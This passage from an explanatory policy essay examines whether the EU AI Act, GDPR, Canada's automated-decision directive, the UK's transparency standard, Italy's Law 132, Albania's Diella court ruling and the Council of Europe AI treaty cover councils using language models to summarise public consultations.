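The Commission's draft guidelines would not cover a summary slanted by accident, like the parliamentary summaries, where nobody had asked the models for a slant. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* quotes the draft test, under which a system must be "directed towards electoral influence, not merely be incidentally capable of it". The organisation welcomes most of the draft but wants it to cover analysis of voters' data that feeds directly into attempts to influence them. It expected the Commission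 to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

### What the high-risk rules require, and when

A high-risk system must be appropriately accurate, and its provider must state its accuracy. People must be able to oversee it, which includes understanding its limits, overriding its output and staying alert to automation bias. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that organisations using such a system must assign competent people to oversee it and inform people when it makes or supports decisions about them.

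None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses discussed here. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A court that started using a tool for drafting judgments in November 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before having to comply.

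One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one of the standards. That is a fair reason to wait, because a duty to be "appropriately" accurate means little until someone defines that word.

One general duty already applies to the council. Anyone who uses an AI system at work must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, taking account of the people on whom the system will be used. The European Union weakened this duty in 2026 by adding that employers need not guarantee any particular level of literacy. A short course on how models omit minority views would probably satisfy it, even if nobody then spotted an omission.

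### A decision about a street is not a decision about a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but she can still demand that a human intervene.

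Suppose Dee, who depends on deliveries, applies for a permit to drive on the closed street, and software rejects her application without any official reviewing it. Article 22 would probably protect her. It would not help her against the closure itself, which may affect her more, because councillors voted on it, so it was not solely automated, and it was a decision about a road rather than about her.

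Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but a human role in the final step does not always rule it out. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By that reasoning, a language model's summary that settles a vote might also count, even though people cast the votes. However, the score concerned a single loan applicant, and the court did not extend Article 22 to decisions about everybody at once.

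The right to an explanation is also limited to decisions about individuals. People subject to an automated decision can request meaningful information about the logic behind it. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that they must receive an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. A council would find it hard to explain in this way why a model filed comment 417 under parking, but it does not have to, because filing a comment is not a decision about the person who wrote it. The AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation, which also covers only decisions that affect an individual and is tied to the postponed high-risk list.

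Other parts of the GDPR are more useful to residents. A comment linked to a named resident is personal data, and a political opinion gets extra protection. Residents can request a copy of their data and have errors corrected. If the council's file wrongly records that Dee supports the closure, she can probably make the council change it. These rights would give some legal backing to sending residents the theme assigned to their comment, but they would not entitle Dee to a fairer summary, because a total of 212 comments about parking is not personal data about anyone.

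Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of its scope. Departments must assess the system's impact, publish the assessment, test for bias and explain decisions to the people affected. At the two highest of four impact levels, a person must make the final decision.

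But the directive applies to administrative decisions about clients, the individuals and businesses a department deals with. Sorting 64,000 responses about a national AI strategy does not appear to be such a decision. The ministry that reported "at least a 90% success rate" could therefore leave "success rate" undefined without breaching the directive.

### Disclosure rules and their exceptions

The AI Act's transparency article, Article 50, has applied since 2 August 2026 and does not depend on the high-risk list. It affects a consultation in three ways:

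- If a chatbot interviews residents, they must be able to tell that they are talking to an AI system.
- Companies whose systems generate text must mark it as artificial in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.
- Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated.

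The third duty seems to fit a consultation report, but the council need not disclose anything if a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. An official could read the summary once, notice nothing wrong and publish it under the council's name without telling residents that a model wrote it. The law therefore treats review as a substitute for disclosure, although reviewers often accept a model's mistakes. The duty also applies only to published text, so it does not cover a summary sent only to councillors.

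The UK has no equivalent law, but it has an Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Under this standard, public bodies publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions that affect the public or deals directly with the public. The record describes what the tool does, which model it uses, how people oversee it and how well it performed in tests. The record for *Consult* follows this standard but does not identify the exact release of the model.

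The standard has been mandatory for central government departments since 2024, but few complied at first. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records as of January 2025, though more have appeared since. Compliance is hard to measure because nobody outside government knows how many tools should have a record. The standard is government policy and carries no fines. Local councils can choose whether to follow it, so an English town council could use the model as in the example without publishing a record.

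Canada has had a similar problem. In 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University listed about 300 uses of AI in the federal government, many times the number of published impact assessments. Many of those uses did not involve decisions that the directive covers, so the gap does not measure non-compliance. But the public would know little about government AI if it relied on the assessments alone.

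### Who remains responsible?

Italy's law on AI, Law 132 of 2025, comes closest to the limit that researchers recommend. Public administrations may use AI only to support their decisions, and the person who decides remains solely responsible for the decision. Administrations must also ensure that the people concerned know how the system works and can trace its use. Unlike the GDPR's Article 22, these duties are not limited to fully automated decisions about one person, so they could well apply to a model that summarises comments on a road closure. The law does not specify how much of the material the official must read before deciding.

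The AI Act's introductory text (European Union, 2024) states that for judges "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity", but it contains no similar sentence about councils or ministries.

In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a minister. Its announced task was to manage public procurement to fight corruption, according to Dnews' *Αλβανία*. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional because Diella is neither human nor an Albanian citizen, and one of them threw a copy of the constitution at Rama. In a video shown to parliament, the Diella character said it had come to help people, not replace them.

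Diella had begun in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on the government's website for public services. According to the government's account, reproduced in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, the assistant had handled 972,000 interactions by September of that year, and 36,000 documents bore its digital seal. These figures show that people used the assistant, but they are not evidence of how well it would judge a tender.

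The presidential decrees behind the appointment made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", Diella, but gave Diella itself no powers. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down these provisions, and on 8 October 2026 it refused. Its reasons, published on 9 November, were partly procedural. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court held that the provisions concerned one person, the prime minister, and set no general rule that the court could review in this kind of case.

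The court then described Diella as a software platform that officials use to process procurement data faster, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. Because Diella was never legally a minister, the constitutional requirements for ministers did not apply.

The court also set conditions for public bodies that use AI. Technology cannot create, extend or transfer a public power, and responsibility always stays with the body or official to whom the law gives that power. The use of AI must have a clear legal basis and human oversight, and officials must be able to suspend a system if someone might have manipulated its data. Two dissenting judges would have struck down the provisions, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale “Diella”*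 (2026) confirms that Diella's appointment and operation remain in force.

The government therefore keeps its virtual minister, but the opposition has a ruling that it is not a minister. A company that loses a tender unfairly can hold the responsible public body to account, and that body cannot blame the software. This addresses the legal part of Parent's worry about an "accountability sink", but not the practical part, because the court did not examine how any tender was decided. An official who signs whatever the platform ranks first would still be the legal decision-maker, just as the councillors were in the high street vote.

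### A treaty that is not yet in force

The broadest rule is in the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights and democracy, which opened for signature in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The treaty covers AI systems used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them, when they could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It defines AI output to include content and predictions as well as decisions.

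States that join the treaty must take measures to protect their democratic processes, including people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. They also need suitable rules on transparency, oversight and responsibility. A model that repeatedly dropped disabled residents' comments from consultations would fit this description much better than it fits the AI Act's list. But the treaty binds states and mostly leaves them to choose their own measures, so a resident could not make the council redo a summary simply by citing it.

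The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the UK, Canada, the United States and Albania, but only one ratification, by the EU in May. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three. The treaty takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so it cannot take effect before February 2027.

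### What the rules leave out

| Rule | Disclosure | Accuracy | Decision by a person | Reaches a model that summarises a consultation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties (from December 2027) | Yes | Yes | Oversight; the final decision only for judges | No |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Yes | No | No | Only if nobody reviews the published text |
| GDPR, rules on automated decisions | Yes | Only for personal data | Yes, with exceptions | No |
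| Canada's directive | Yes | Testing and monitoring | At the two highest impact levels | Apparently not |
| Italy's Law 132 | Yes | No | Yes | Probably |
| UK recording standard | Yes | Test results, with no minimum | No | In central government, if it significantly influences a decision |
| Council of Europe treaty (not in force) | Left to each state | General duty to promote reliability | Oversight, left to each state | Yes |

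These rules require disclosure most often and accuracy least often. None sets a minimum accuracy for summaries of public opinion. A simple percentage would not work well, because a council could choose whichever measure made its tool look best. A more useful rule would require a blind test on comments the council had received, with published results that include how often the model missed points few people raised.

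The rules that reserve decisions to a person have a different weakness, because compliance depends on who signs. A law could instead require evidence that the official was able to disagree, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers caught. Nothing in the table gives residents a right to see which comments a summary left out, which is what the wheelchair users in the example would most need to know.

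Older law may help them more than any of these rules. English courts require public bodies to conscientiously consider consultation responses, a principle the UK Supreme Court endorsed in *Moseley* in 2014. The Equality Act 2010 also requires councils to have due regard to the needs of disabled people. Neither rule mentions AI, but both apply whether a model or an official wrote the summary. If councillors closed the street without considering how people who cannot walk far would reach the shops, a court could overturn the decision.

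But someone would have to bring the case, and the time limit for such challenges is usually three months at most. A wheelchair user who read that 212 residents were worried about parking would have little reason to suspect that her own comment had been counted among them. She could request the comments under freedom of information law if she thought to.
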